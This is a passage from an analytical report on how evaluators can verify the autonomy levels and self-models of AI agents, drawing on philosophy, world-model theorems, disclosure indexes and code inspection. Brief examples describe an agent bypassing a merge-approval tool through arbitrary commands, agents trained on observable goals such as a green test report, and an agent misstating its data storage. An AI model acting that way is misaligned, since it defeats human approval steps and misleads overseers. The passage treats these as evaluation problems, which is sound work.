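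*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, disputes his conclusion. It argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, whatever its internal processes are like. Whichever view is right, sensible conversation does not prove that a system has reached ConsScale's level 7 or Presgraves's level 3. Both levels are defined by what is inside the system, and sensible conversation can occur without the self-models they require.

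### What size rules out

Nobody is going to build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. He estimates, on some admittedly arbitrary assumptions, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test might take 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The numbers are also enormous for language models, which read and write tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³, strings of 20 tokens. A table with a reply for each string would need as many entries.

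Most of those strings are gibberish, and the table's builder could give them all the same stock reply, so a fairer count would include only grammatical English. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, which is far fewer but still too many for anyone to write replies to.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But someone rating a real agent can reasonably assume that it fits into a data centre. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the objection precise. The table "works", but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

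Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculates how long a conversation must be to expose a machine that relies on stored replies. He starts from a physical estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits, and rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. English carries about five bits of information per word, so each word multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 32. That number passes 10²⁰⁰ after roughly 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even a machine as large as the universe could not store replies for every conversation of that length.

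The tester also has to choose the conversations at random, because a machine that knows the questions in advance needs only one entry per question, however long the questions are. A modest random sample supports a conclusion about all the conversations the tester never tried. Shieber says a system has a general capacity if it can reply sensibly to at least half of all possible conversations. By his formula, a system below this threshold has about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of replying sensibly to three-quarters of a thousand randomly chosen conversations.

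Block also replies that anyone who defines intelligence as sensible conversation *without exponential storage* has added a condition on the inside of the machine, as psychologism requires. Shieber accepts the condition and argues that conversation can test for it. He seems right, at least if we accept overwhelming odds in place of logical proof. Behaviour can show something about internal structure, namely that the system does not rely on a complete list of answers.

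That excludes very little that a rater would want to exclude. Instead of keeping one bit, a parity machine could count all the ones and then check whether the total is odd. It would hold different information from the one-bit machine, but both are small and correct at every length, so parity tests will never separate them, whereas a test at length four exposed the table. Similarly, the two coding agents need only trivial storage to repeat a sentence or check a setting, so an argument from size can't determine which of them is at Presgraves's level 2 and which is at level 3.

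### The same outputs without feedback

A designer can also remove a running state without using a table. In a recurrent network, some connections carry signals back, so earlier computations affect later ones. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper about vision, explains how to convert a recurrent network into a feedforward one by making a copy of the network for each time step and connecting each copy to the next. The resulting network is equivalent to the original for as many steps as there are copies.

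Unfolding the parity machine for strings of up to three digits takes three copies of its flipping rule. The first copy handles the first digit and passes "odd" or "even" to the second, which handles the next digit and passes its result to the third. Each copy works once, and no component keeps a running record. Strings of up to 20 digits need 20 copies, whereas a lookup table would need over two million entries. Size is therefore a much weaker objection to unfolding than to Block's machine.

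Doerig and colleagues turned this construction into the "unfolding argument" in 2019. They were criticising theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure, above all integrated information theory, which uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far a system forms an integrated whole. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) summarises the argument. A feedforward system with Φ = 0 can perfectly emulate the inputs and outputs of a system with feedback and Φ above zero. Under the theory, only the system with feedback is conscious, but no behavioural experiment could show whether that is correct. People who worked with the theory already knew the mathematics. *Consciousness* (2014) had stated that a feedforward network can approximate one with feedback for a limited number of steps, generally with many more nodes and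 connections.

Language models complicate the contrast because the feedback can run outside the network. *The Token Not Taken* describes how a model writes one token at a time, with each token becoming part of the input for the next. A rater who examines a single step may find no record of earlier steps carried over inside the network, but the growing text is such a record. Whether a rater finds a running internal state in a coding agent can therefore depend on whether they examine the model or the whole system.

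Critics have challenged the premises of the unfolding argument on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds, according to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025). *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) offers the reply most useful to a rater. Unfolding preserves a system's input-output behaviour only for input streams up to a chosen length, and it does not preserve how the mechanism would respond to interference.

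In the parity example, an engineer could fix the first machine's bit at "even", which would make it wrong about all seven of the short strings that contain an odd number of ones. Changing one line of the second machine's table would make it wrong about only one string. These interventions distinguish machines that no test up to length three could tell apart. But they require access to the machines' internals, and with a trained network even that may leave more than one possible explanation.

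### When reports are the only check

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalise the unfolding argument to almost all theories of consciousness. An experimenter tests such a theory by applying it to internal data, such as a brain scan, to predict what the subject experiences. The experimenter also infers what the subject actually experiences from reports or other behaviour, and a mismatch between the prediction and the inference falsifies the theory.

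Suppose the experimenter replaces the subject with a system that gives the same reports but works differently inside. The inferred experience stays the same because the reports do, but the theory's prediction can change if it depends on internal data. If it changes, the theory has made two different predictions for one inferred experience, and at least one of them is wrong. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that if predictions and inferences are independent, every minimally informative theory is false before anyone runs an experiment. A theorist could avoid this by tying the predictions strictly to the reports, but then no mismatch could occur and the theory would be unfalsifiable.

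Kleiner and Hoel write about consciousness, but a rater of self-models can run into the same difficulty. Suppose the rater holds that a self-model must get its information from the system's own state. The coding agent that checks its setting then has a self-model, and the agent that repeats the updated sentence does not. If the rater tests these ratings by interviewing the agents, both give the same answers, so one of the ratings looks wrong. The rater could remove the conflict by deciding that any agent that answers correctly has a self-model, but "has a self-model" would then mean "answers correctly".

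Kleiner and Hoel assume that nobody can observe an experience directly, so consciousness researchers can compare a prediction only with reports. But the company's engineers can look up an approval setting, so the dilemma is serious only for raters outside the company.

Philosophers and scientists still disagree about how many theories the argument affects. In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) claims to prove that no suitable replacement exists for a broad class of functionalist theories, which identify mental states by what they do. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) claims the opposite and replaces each program with the shortest one that computes the same function. Either this replacement changes a theory's prediction, which creates a mismatch, or it never does, which means the details of the original program did not matter to the theory.

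### What competent choices reveal

Other theorists have tried to prove that some kinds of competence are impossible without a model. The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, from 1970. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always responds to the same situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this policy a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this result establishes much less than people usually take the theorem to mean, which is that anything capable of controlling a system must be a model of that system.

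The policy could be to take the same action in every situation. If the best way to keep a shed at a steady temperature is to leave the heater on, a heater with a jammed switch is a good regulator, and by the theorem it is a model of the shed. Yet the heater contains no information about how the shed loses heat or what would happen with the heater off. Being a model in the theorem's sense is therefore not enough to show that a system has an internal model.

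Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove a stronger result with a stricter definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean something specific, namely a set of approximate probabilities for what happens next when an agent takes a given action in a given state. They make these assumptions:

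- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state of the environment. Its policy is deterministic, and its choice depends on its goal and on what has happened so far.
- Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the lab and then pressing a button, or a choice between such sequences. The largest number of sub-goals in a sequence is the depth, n.
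- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

They then extract the probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a delivery robot has to use a worn lift button that works 70% of the time. The experimenter gives it a goal that involves pressing the button ten times and can be achieved in two ways. One way succeeds if the lift comes at most r times, and the other if it comes more than r times. The robot has to commit to one with its first move, say by turning left for "at most" and right for "more than".

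When r is 6, the probability that the lift will come more than six times is about 65%, so a competent robot turns right. When r is 7, the probability that it will come at most seven times is about 62%, so the robot turns left. The experimenter can infer the 70% from the switch at seven out of ten, without asking the robot for a probability or looking at its code, and can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

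An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, because the two options are almost equally good near the switching point. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem limits the error to

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is √(0.42 / 90), or about 0.07, so the estimate lies between 0.63 and 0.77. For an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the right-hand side is about 0.20 at the same depth, and the agent would need goals of depth 901 to bring it down to 0.07. Competence over long sequences can therefore make up for a high failure rate.

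The formula gives much less assurance about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the first agent's limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent might have no information that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn unlikely transitions, but these may be the transitions that matter in a safety assessment.

They also prove that long sequences are necessary. An agent that cares only about the state immediately after its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities, because it only has to pick the best action, and many different sets of probabilities can make the same action best.

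Real agents will not meet the assumptions exactly, so Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents that broke them, trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the worst-case limit useless. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but a 20-state environment is far smaller than a software company's code.

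The theorem is compatible with Block's argument, because Block is concerned with how a system produces its behaviour and the theorem with what information that behaviour requires. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but they say that this does not show how the agent uses it, for example whether it plans. The proof relies only on the agent's choices. An immense table that listed a good action for every history and every goal would make the same choices, so it would also contain a world model in this sense.

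### Random agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their surroundings, as many AI agents do. The failure rate δ must now be below 0.5, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could choose between two options by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For the worn lift button, with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the limit on the error is about 0.07 if the agent may choose at random and about 0.05 if it is deterministic. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

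Oddly, as Cifuentes discusses, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof concern what actually happens and have no time limit, so the agent can do no better than commit to one option and then wander at random. That first choice contains all the relevant information, and the agent may achieve its goal without being able to tell.

Cifuentes notes that if the goals are about what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without any knowledge of the underlying world. This limitation matters for coding agents because companies often train and grade them on goals about observations, such as "the test report is green", which differ from goals about the state of the program, such as "the bug is gone". Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, and most users care how long an agent takes.

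### From a model of the world to a model of oneself

A robot can have excellent information about lifts and none about itself. The theorem covers the probabilities of the environment, and whether any of these concern the agent depends on where the theorist draws the line between agent and environment. For example, the theorem shows that a robot competent at long errands must have information about how fast its battery drains, but only if the battery level is part of the state.

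Whether the theorem covers skill depends on a similar choice. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer. If the theorist treats "attempt the repair" as a single action, its probability of success depends partly on how good the robot is at repairs. An experimenter could estimate that probability from the point at which the robot prefers to fetch the engineer. Knowing this probability is close to the self-knowledge that *Agents of Chaos* requires at L3. If the theorist instead lists every turn of the screwdriver as a separate action, the probabilities describe what happens to screws and panels, and none of them measures the robot's overall skill.

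Even in the favourable case, the theorem does not show where the robot's information came from. The robot may have worked out its success rate from its own record, or its manufacturer may have measured the rate in a laboratory and programmed it in. The theorem also assumes that probabilities never change, so it does not show whether the robot would revise its estimate. If the company replaces the robot's arm with a less precise one, the robot's chance of success falls, but the theorem does not show that it will start calling the engineer sooner.

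The results therefore bear on different parts of the claim that a system has a self-model:

| Result | Component claims it touches | What follows for a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | Comes from the system's own state | Correct answers can come entirely from the programmers |
| Unfolding argument | Comes from the system's own state; revised | Behaviour over a limited number of steps does not establish a running record |
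| Substitution argument (Kleiner and Hoel) | Any claim that the rater defines by internal data, above all where the information comes from | Reports alone cannot confirm it |
| Good regulator theorem | Meant to support "holds information", about the environment | Very little, since a constant policy can satisfy it |
| World-model theorem (Richens and colleagues) | Holds information; correct; changes behaviour only in the sense that choices reflect the information | Both of the first two hold for the environment, and for the system only where it is part of the state |
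| Cifuentes's extension | The same as the world-model theorem | The same, with weaker limits for agents that choose at random |

Anyone using the world-model theorem to support a level would first have to show that the agent is competent across a suitable set of long goals. The method for estimating probabilities is only as reliable as that evidence. The agent's world would also have to allow it to get from any state to any other. A coding agent that deletes the only copy of a customer database cannot return to its earlier state. The proof depends on repeating an action many times and counting the outcomes, so it does not apply to the chance that such a deletion goes wrong.

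## Documents and source code

An engineer can find out whether a coding agent could delete a customer database without letting it try, by reading the agent's list of tools, its account's access rights and the conditions under which it has to ask for approval. People who can't see the code may find some of the same facts in the developer's documentation. This evidence is easy and safe to collect, and it covers events that are too rare or too damaging to test. But it describes how the system is set up, and how far that can verify a level depends on what the level grades.

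### Levels that follow the maker's intention

J3016, the SAE standard for cars, bases a driving feature's level on what its maker designed it to do. Suppose a company is testing a car designed to drive around a city centre with nobody ready to take over. For now, an employee sits at the wheel, watches the road and brakes when something goes wrong. She does everything a Level 2 driver does, but the feature is at Level 4 because the company intends to run it without her.

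A rater can check whether a declared level is consistent with the maker's other documents. A Level 3 feature needs a way to prompt the driver to take over, so a design without one contradicts the declaration. A Level 4 feature needs a list of the conditions it can handle and a plan for what the car does when they end. If the owner's manual tells the driver to watch the road at all times, a declaration of Level 3 or above is hard to believe.

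None of these checks shows that the feature works. A car designed for Level 4 that keeps hitting kerbs is still a Level 4 car, though a bad one. An observer also can't tell which level the maker intended by watching the car drive. Two companies could declare Level 2 and Level 4 for cars with the same sensors and software, and no measurement of how the cars drive would prove either declaration wrong.

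One company can also describe the same product in two ways. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), an announcement by the California Department of Motor Vehicles, Tesla began advertising driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in May 2021. Tesla also wrote on its website that the system was "designed to be able to conduct" short and long trips with "no action required" by the person in the driver's seat. Read literally, this states a design intent that fits Level 4 or 5, but the features needed an alert driver, as at Level 2.

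The DMV filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. The judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that the judge placed the names in an unlawful tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". In December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

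Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. But Tesla was by then suing the DMV in the Superior Court of California, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The company argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early October 2026.

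The DMV had to decide only whether Tesla's slogan misled people, not which SAE level the cars met. Tesla's warnings to drivers point to Level 2, while its slogan suggested something higher. The DMV compared the advertised claim with what the cars could do and found that they could not operate as autonomous vehicles. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a separate lawsuit that buyers could not sue as a class because, as Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains, there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware.

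### What the developers of 30 agents disclose

Developers of AI agents often don't declare a level, so outsiders have to infer one from what those developers have published. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* for 30 general-purpose agents publicly available at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They filled in 45 fields for each agent (1,350 in total), covering the product, the company behind it, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, how the agent deals with websites and other systems, and safety.

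The annotators read documentation, websites, papers and company policies, and where they could, they opened an account or a demo to look at the interface. They did not test how any agent behaved. Each annotator filled in a group of fields and a colleague reviewed every entry. They disagreed on only 37 of the 1,350 entries. This probably makes the documents look clearer than they are, because a reviewer is more likely to accept an existing answer than to reach the same answer independently.

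Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy using Feng and colleagues' five user roles, from operator (L1) to observer (L5), and mostly gave ranges. They placed chat assistants at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. Enterprise agents are at L1 or L2 while an employee designs them with AI help, and often at L3 to L5 once an incoming email or a database change can trigger them. A range is more accurate than a single number for a product like ChatGPT, whose ordinary chat is at L1 and whose "deep research" function is at L3 to L5. But it is also less useful, since "L3 to L5" covers both an agent that asks for the user's preferences and one whose user can only watch.

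Documents also leave some placements in doubt. Staufer and colleagues put HubSpot's Breeze agents at L5 when they run on automatic triggers. In the original definition, an L5 user has an emergency off-switch, but Breeze is one of four products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent. Perhaps HubSpot built an off-switch and didn't describe it, or perhaps a running Breeze agent does not fit the scale. Anyone with an account could check by trying to stop a running agent.

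The annotators found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or about 17%. Most of the gaps are in safety, where 135 of 240 fields are empty (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (8%). Enterprise agents lack 66% of the safety information, browser agents 60% and chat agents 44%. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) also found plentiful information on capabilities and little on safety.

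A developer may have a safeguard even if its field is empty. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they could confirm that something does not exist. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index therefore measures disclosure well but safety much less well. This distinction may matter less for a claimed level, because it is reasonable to expect a company that wants credit for an approval step to describe it.

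Even a full set of documents may describe the underlying model rather than the deployed system, which is what a level of autonomy applies to. Most developers publish safety evaluations only of the model, if they publish any. Staufer and colleagues count four products with a safety document about the agent itself (two in one of their case studies). A careful reader may learn a great deal about a model's tendencies from the other products' documents, but nothing about what happens when someone connects the model to a company's email.

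### Reading autonomy from code

For seven of the 30 agents, the developer has published the code of the scaffold, so an inspector does not have to rely on a description. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried to rate agents from such code without running them. They chose applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework in which several agents can talk to each other and use tools. They rated each application on two attributes of its possible impact (actions and environment) and three of human oversight, with three levels for each attribute:

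| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools set up for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of exchanges | Flexible, but with a set limit | No set limit |
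| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Most of these ratings depend on a setting that an inspector can search for. AutoGen, for example, has a parameter for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". To rate actions, the inspector checks whether the developer has explicitly switched code execution off. If not, the application counts as able to run any code.

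Three researchers rated ten applications. Five were the most popular projects that depend on AutoGen, and Cihon and colleagues chose the other five for their significance. The raters then settled on a consensus rating for each. To measure how well they had agreed, Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same rating. Pₑ is the share that would match if the raters handed out the same mix of ratings at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. Overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement, but kappa for single attributes ranged from 0.30 for actions to 0.67 for orchestration.

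The value for actions looks alarming until one works out what it means. In the consensus ratings, eight applications are "higher" and two are "middle". Two raters who gave out those ratings at random would match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A kappa of 0.30 then corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32, or roughly 78%. This is an approximation, because Fleiss' formula takes the mix of ratings from all three raters and not from their consensus. The same calculation for every attribute gives these results:

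| Attribute | Consensus ratings (lower / middle / higher) | Published kappa | Chance agreement (approximate) | Raw agreement (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 | 38% | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 | 54% | 84% |
| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 | 54% | 82% |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 | 50% | 74% |
| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 | 68% | 78% |

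The raters agreed about actions almost as often as about orchestration, but the kappa for actions is much lower because nearly every application could run any code. A rater who always wrote "higher" would have matched the consensus in eight cases out of ten. The low kappa shows that these ten applications give little evidence that raters can pick out the exceptions, not that the raters were careless.

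Ten applications are also too few for a stable figure. If two raters had rated one application "higher" and the third had rated it "middle", changing the third rating to "higher" would have made two more of the 30 pairs agree and raised the kappa for actions from 0.30 to about 0.51. The overall kappa of 0.64 also needs some care, because the average for the five attributes is only 0.54. Pooling all 50 ratings probably explains the difference. The pooled ratings are more varied, which lowers chance agreement to about 38%, so kappa rises somewhat just because the raters treated actions and observability differently.

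Cihon and colleagues attribute part of the raters' disagreement to the code. A developer can add custom tools or a second framework, so the AutoGen settings don't list everything an agent can do. Raters also struggled to distinguish developers' debugging logs from information that lets a user follow what the agent is doing.

Agreement among the raters would not prove their ratings right. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, each have one sub-agent that involves a human and others that never do. Under the published rule, that mixture should be rated "middle", but the consensus rating is "higher" for Dream Team and "lower" for GraphRag_Ollama. The raters may have had good reasons, such as which sub-agent does the important work, but then they were judging the application and not just reading a setting. There is a smaller inconsistency in the observability ratings, where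 the text says that no application was rated "lower" but the table of results lists five. "Lower" is probably a mistake for "higher", because the text goes on to explain why open-source projects tend to keep logs.

Even a correct reading of the human-input setting may reveal little about an agent's autonomy. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but it may carry on after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. The code shows where the approvals are, but deciding which agent has more autonomy requires a judgement about which actions matter.

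Several of the applications are platforms on which users build their own agents. The code fixes a range of possible levels and users choose one when they configure the agent, so defaults matter a lot. Most of the developers kept AutoGen's defaults, although Composio consistently overrode the one that confines code to a container.

Code is strongest as evidence of what an agent cannot do, provided that the inspector checks every way the agent could do it. Suppose the company's coding agent has a "merge" tool that requires an engineer's approval. An inspector who finds this check might conclude that the agent can't merge alone. But if the agent can also run any command, and its account has permission to change the shared code, it can merge without using the tool. The missing line that makes an agent "higher" for actions therefore also weakens the evidence that its approval step is effective.

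Code can also distinguish the two coding agents that gave the same answer about merging, one by repeating a sentence and the other by checking its setting. An inspector could read the scaffold and find out in a few minutes which agent has a function that reads the setting. The function is evidence that the information comes from the system's own state, which no conversation could establish, but it isn't conclusive because a language model that has such a function may answer without calling it.

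### Stored is not the same as active

Many agents have a file of memories or a passage of instructions that describes who they are. These are easy to find and look very much like a self-model, but *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) explains why finding them doesn't establish much. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next and works only from the text in its current input, so a rule in a file can affect a decision only if the scaffold has put it into that input, or enforces it in some other way, by the time the agent decides.

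Suppose a coding agent's files record that it works on the payments code and that an engineer must approve every change to that code. The agent needs both facts to know that its merges require approval. If a user asks about the agent's job and then about the approval rule, the scaffold fetches the relevant fact each time and the agent answers correctly. But when the agent is about to merge a change, the scaffold may fetch only one of the facts, and the agent merges without approval.

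Perrier and Bennett make this precise by dividing an agent's identity into "ingredients", such as its name, its role and each of its constraints, and logging which ingredients are active at each step. They then look at windows of several steps and compute two scores:

- *Weak persistence* is the share of windows in which every ingredient is active at some step or other.
- *Strong persistence* is the share of windows that contain at least one step at which all the ingredients are active together.

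Strong persistence is never higher than weak persistence, and the gap between them can be as wide as possible. For example, if one ingredient is active only at even-numbered steps and another only at odd-numbered steps, every window of two steps contains both, so weak persistence is 1. But the two are never active at the same step, so strong persistence is 0. Asking an agent about itself one question at a time tests little more than weak persistence.

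Under favourable assumptions, a memory scaffold that searches the agent's files for missing ingredients raises the weak persistence score. But it can also lower the strong persistence score, because the retrieved documents take up space in the input and can push out part of a compact description that used to be there at every step.

It is not yet known how often this happens. Perrier and Bennett prove that such agents are possible and predict how different designs will compare, but they have not measured any. One of their theorems caps the number of ingredients at the length of the input divided by the length of the shortest ingredient. An input of 200,000 tokens still has room for 2,000 rules of 100 tokens each, so trouble is more likely to come from a scaffold that fetches the wrong things than from a lack of space.

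Strong persistence is also neither sufficient nor necessary for good conduct. The definition requires everything to be active at one step in the window, but this need not be the step at which the agent acts, so a rater who cares about merges should check the inputs at the moment of merging. Even then, as Perrier and Bennett acknowledge, a model can effectively ignore text in its input. Conversely, an agent might have both facts together early on, write "ask before merging" into its plan, and later follow the plan correctly without either fact in its input.

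Reading the code is more decisive when the code contradicts what an agent says about itself. In one of Perrier and Bennett's examples, a user asks an agent whether it protects privacy. The agent answers that it never stores personal data, but an inspector can see in the code that its memory module is still writing the raw conversation to disk. Correcting the agent in conversation would not help much, because an instruction can change only the ingredients that depend on text. If four ingredients have drifted and three are tool permissions, better instructions can correct at most one.

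### A score for self-models

*Functional Consciousness* (2026), a preprint from April 2026 that has not been through peer review, goes further and proposes a number for how much of a self-model a system has. It leaves subjective experience aside and counts as a self-model any internal representation of the system's own states, processes or capacities that its general reasoning can use. The Functional Consciousness Score of a self-model is

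FCS = R × P

R is the information, in bits, that the self-model's variables carry about the system's actual state. It equals the number of variables multiplied by the average information in each. P, "reasoning power", is meant to capture how fast the range of distinguishable future states grows as the system reasons. A city map scores zero because it is detailed but can't reason. A language model without memory also scores zero, because the preprint assigns it no lasting information about itself to reason with.

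The main worked example is a Waymo robotaxi, scored from a public description of its design. The estimate uses about 40 variables: 12 for the car's motion, 8 for steering, brakes and wheels, and about 20 for its planned path. Each variable takes about 14 bits, enough to distinguish some 16,000 values, so R is 560 bits. The preprint calculates P as half the number of variables times the logarithm of the number of reasoning steps, which gives 20 × log₂(100), or about 133. The score is 560 × 133, or about 74,500.

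Someone with access to the car's software could check much of the first half of this calculation. They could confirm that a variable for speed exists, compare it with the car's real speed and look for the parts of the planner that use it. This kind of check is the most useful idea in the preprint, and it would give good evidence that the system holds information about itself and that the information can change its behaviour.

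The total is much less trustworthy. The preprint gives it a margin of about an order of magnitude in each direction, so the true figure could be from about 7,500 to 745,000. The lower end is below the 8,000 of ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, and not far above the 5,600 of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The score also depends on how an evaluator divides up the car's information, because P grows with the number of variables. Spreading the same 560 bits over 80 variables instead of 40 would leave R unchanged but double the score to about 149,000. Cihon and colleagues used three raters to measure how far people agree about a few settings in a file. The preprint reports no such check, although its task leaves far more to judgement.

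The score R is especially weak on two of the five component claims. It measures how closely a variable follows the system's state, not whether the variable is correct. If a coding agent always reports the opposite of its approval setting, its report carries as much information about the setting as a true one. R also ignores where the information comes from, so a sentence that the company's script keeps up to date follows the setting as closely as a direct check does.

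The preprint infers self-models from behaviour when a system's internal structure is unknown. It gives the analogy of an accounting program that always charges the right sales tax. The program must hold data on where the goods come from, where they are going and what they are, whether it uses a table, a rule or a neural network. Similarly, the preprint argues that if an agent's reports about an internal state change because that state changes, the agent must have a functional model of the state.

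The preprint applies the method to *The Mark on the Wall*, a story by Virginia Woolf, to work out what a mind would need in order to produce each remark the narrator makes about herself. Combining the results with an existing design for a reasoning system gives a catalogue of 46 self-models in ten areas, from body and energy to ethics. The catalogue may well be helpful as a list of things to look for, but it is a weak test, because a program that had stored the story could print the same remarks, as Block's machine would. In response, the preprint argues that anyone who describes thoughts like these repeatedly and consistently must have the self-models behind them, but Block's argument puts that inference in doubt.

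The line between known and unknown structures is also unclear. *Functional Consciousness* classes humans and Generative Agents (simulated townspeople run by a language model with a memory) as systems whose self-models one must infer from behaviour, yet it gives them precise-looking scores of about 10 million and 6.5 million, based on estimates of how many variables they track. With a margin of error like Waymo's, the two scores would be indistinguishable.

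The principle is sounder than its application to Woolf, because the word "because" in it requires a causal link between an agent's internal state and its report. Testing for that link means changing the state, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the report changes too. A company can do this to its coding agent by switching the approval setting, but nobody can do it to the narrator of a story.

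## Behavioural tests

One small behavioural test is to switch a coding agent's approval setting and see whether its answer changes. The tester doesn't need to see the code or rely on the developer's word. To assign a level, however, the tester must infer a property such as "self-directed" or "knows its own limits" from a record of what the system did, and several quite different properties can usually produce the same record.

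### Six systems on one scale

Presgraves's Autonomous Agency Scale rates self-directed behaviour from outside. Besides Self-Awareness, its dimensions are Cognitive Autonomy (processing without a prompt), Temporal Persistence (memory and identity across sessions), Environmental Agency, Social Agency, Creative Agency and Goal Formation. A rater gives two levels on each dimension. The active level covers work or conversation that a user has started. The idle level, which Presgraves calls "Ambient", covers periods when no user is engaged and no task is running. The first version combined the two into one level, so raters couldn't use it to distinguish an agent that works alone for an hour and then stops from one that carries on when nobody has asked for anything.

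Presgraves published ratings of six systems in July 2026. For five of them, the evidence was documentation, vendors' technical reports, published system prompts and observed product behaviour as of May 2026. The sixth is Airi, a companion program with changing moods, a "background thought engine" and messages that it sends unprompted. Presgraves developed Airi, interacted with it for about eleven months and was the only rater for all six systems. Each cell below gives the active level and then the idle level:

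| Dimension | Airi | Hermes Agent | Manus 1.6 Max | Claude Code | Siri | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Temporal | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Environmental | 4 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
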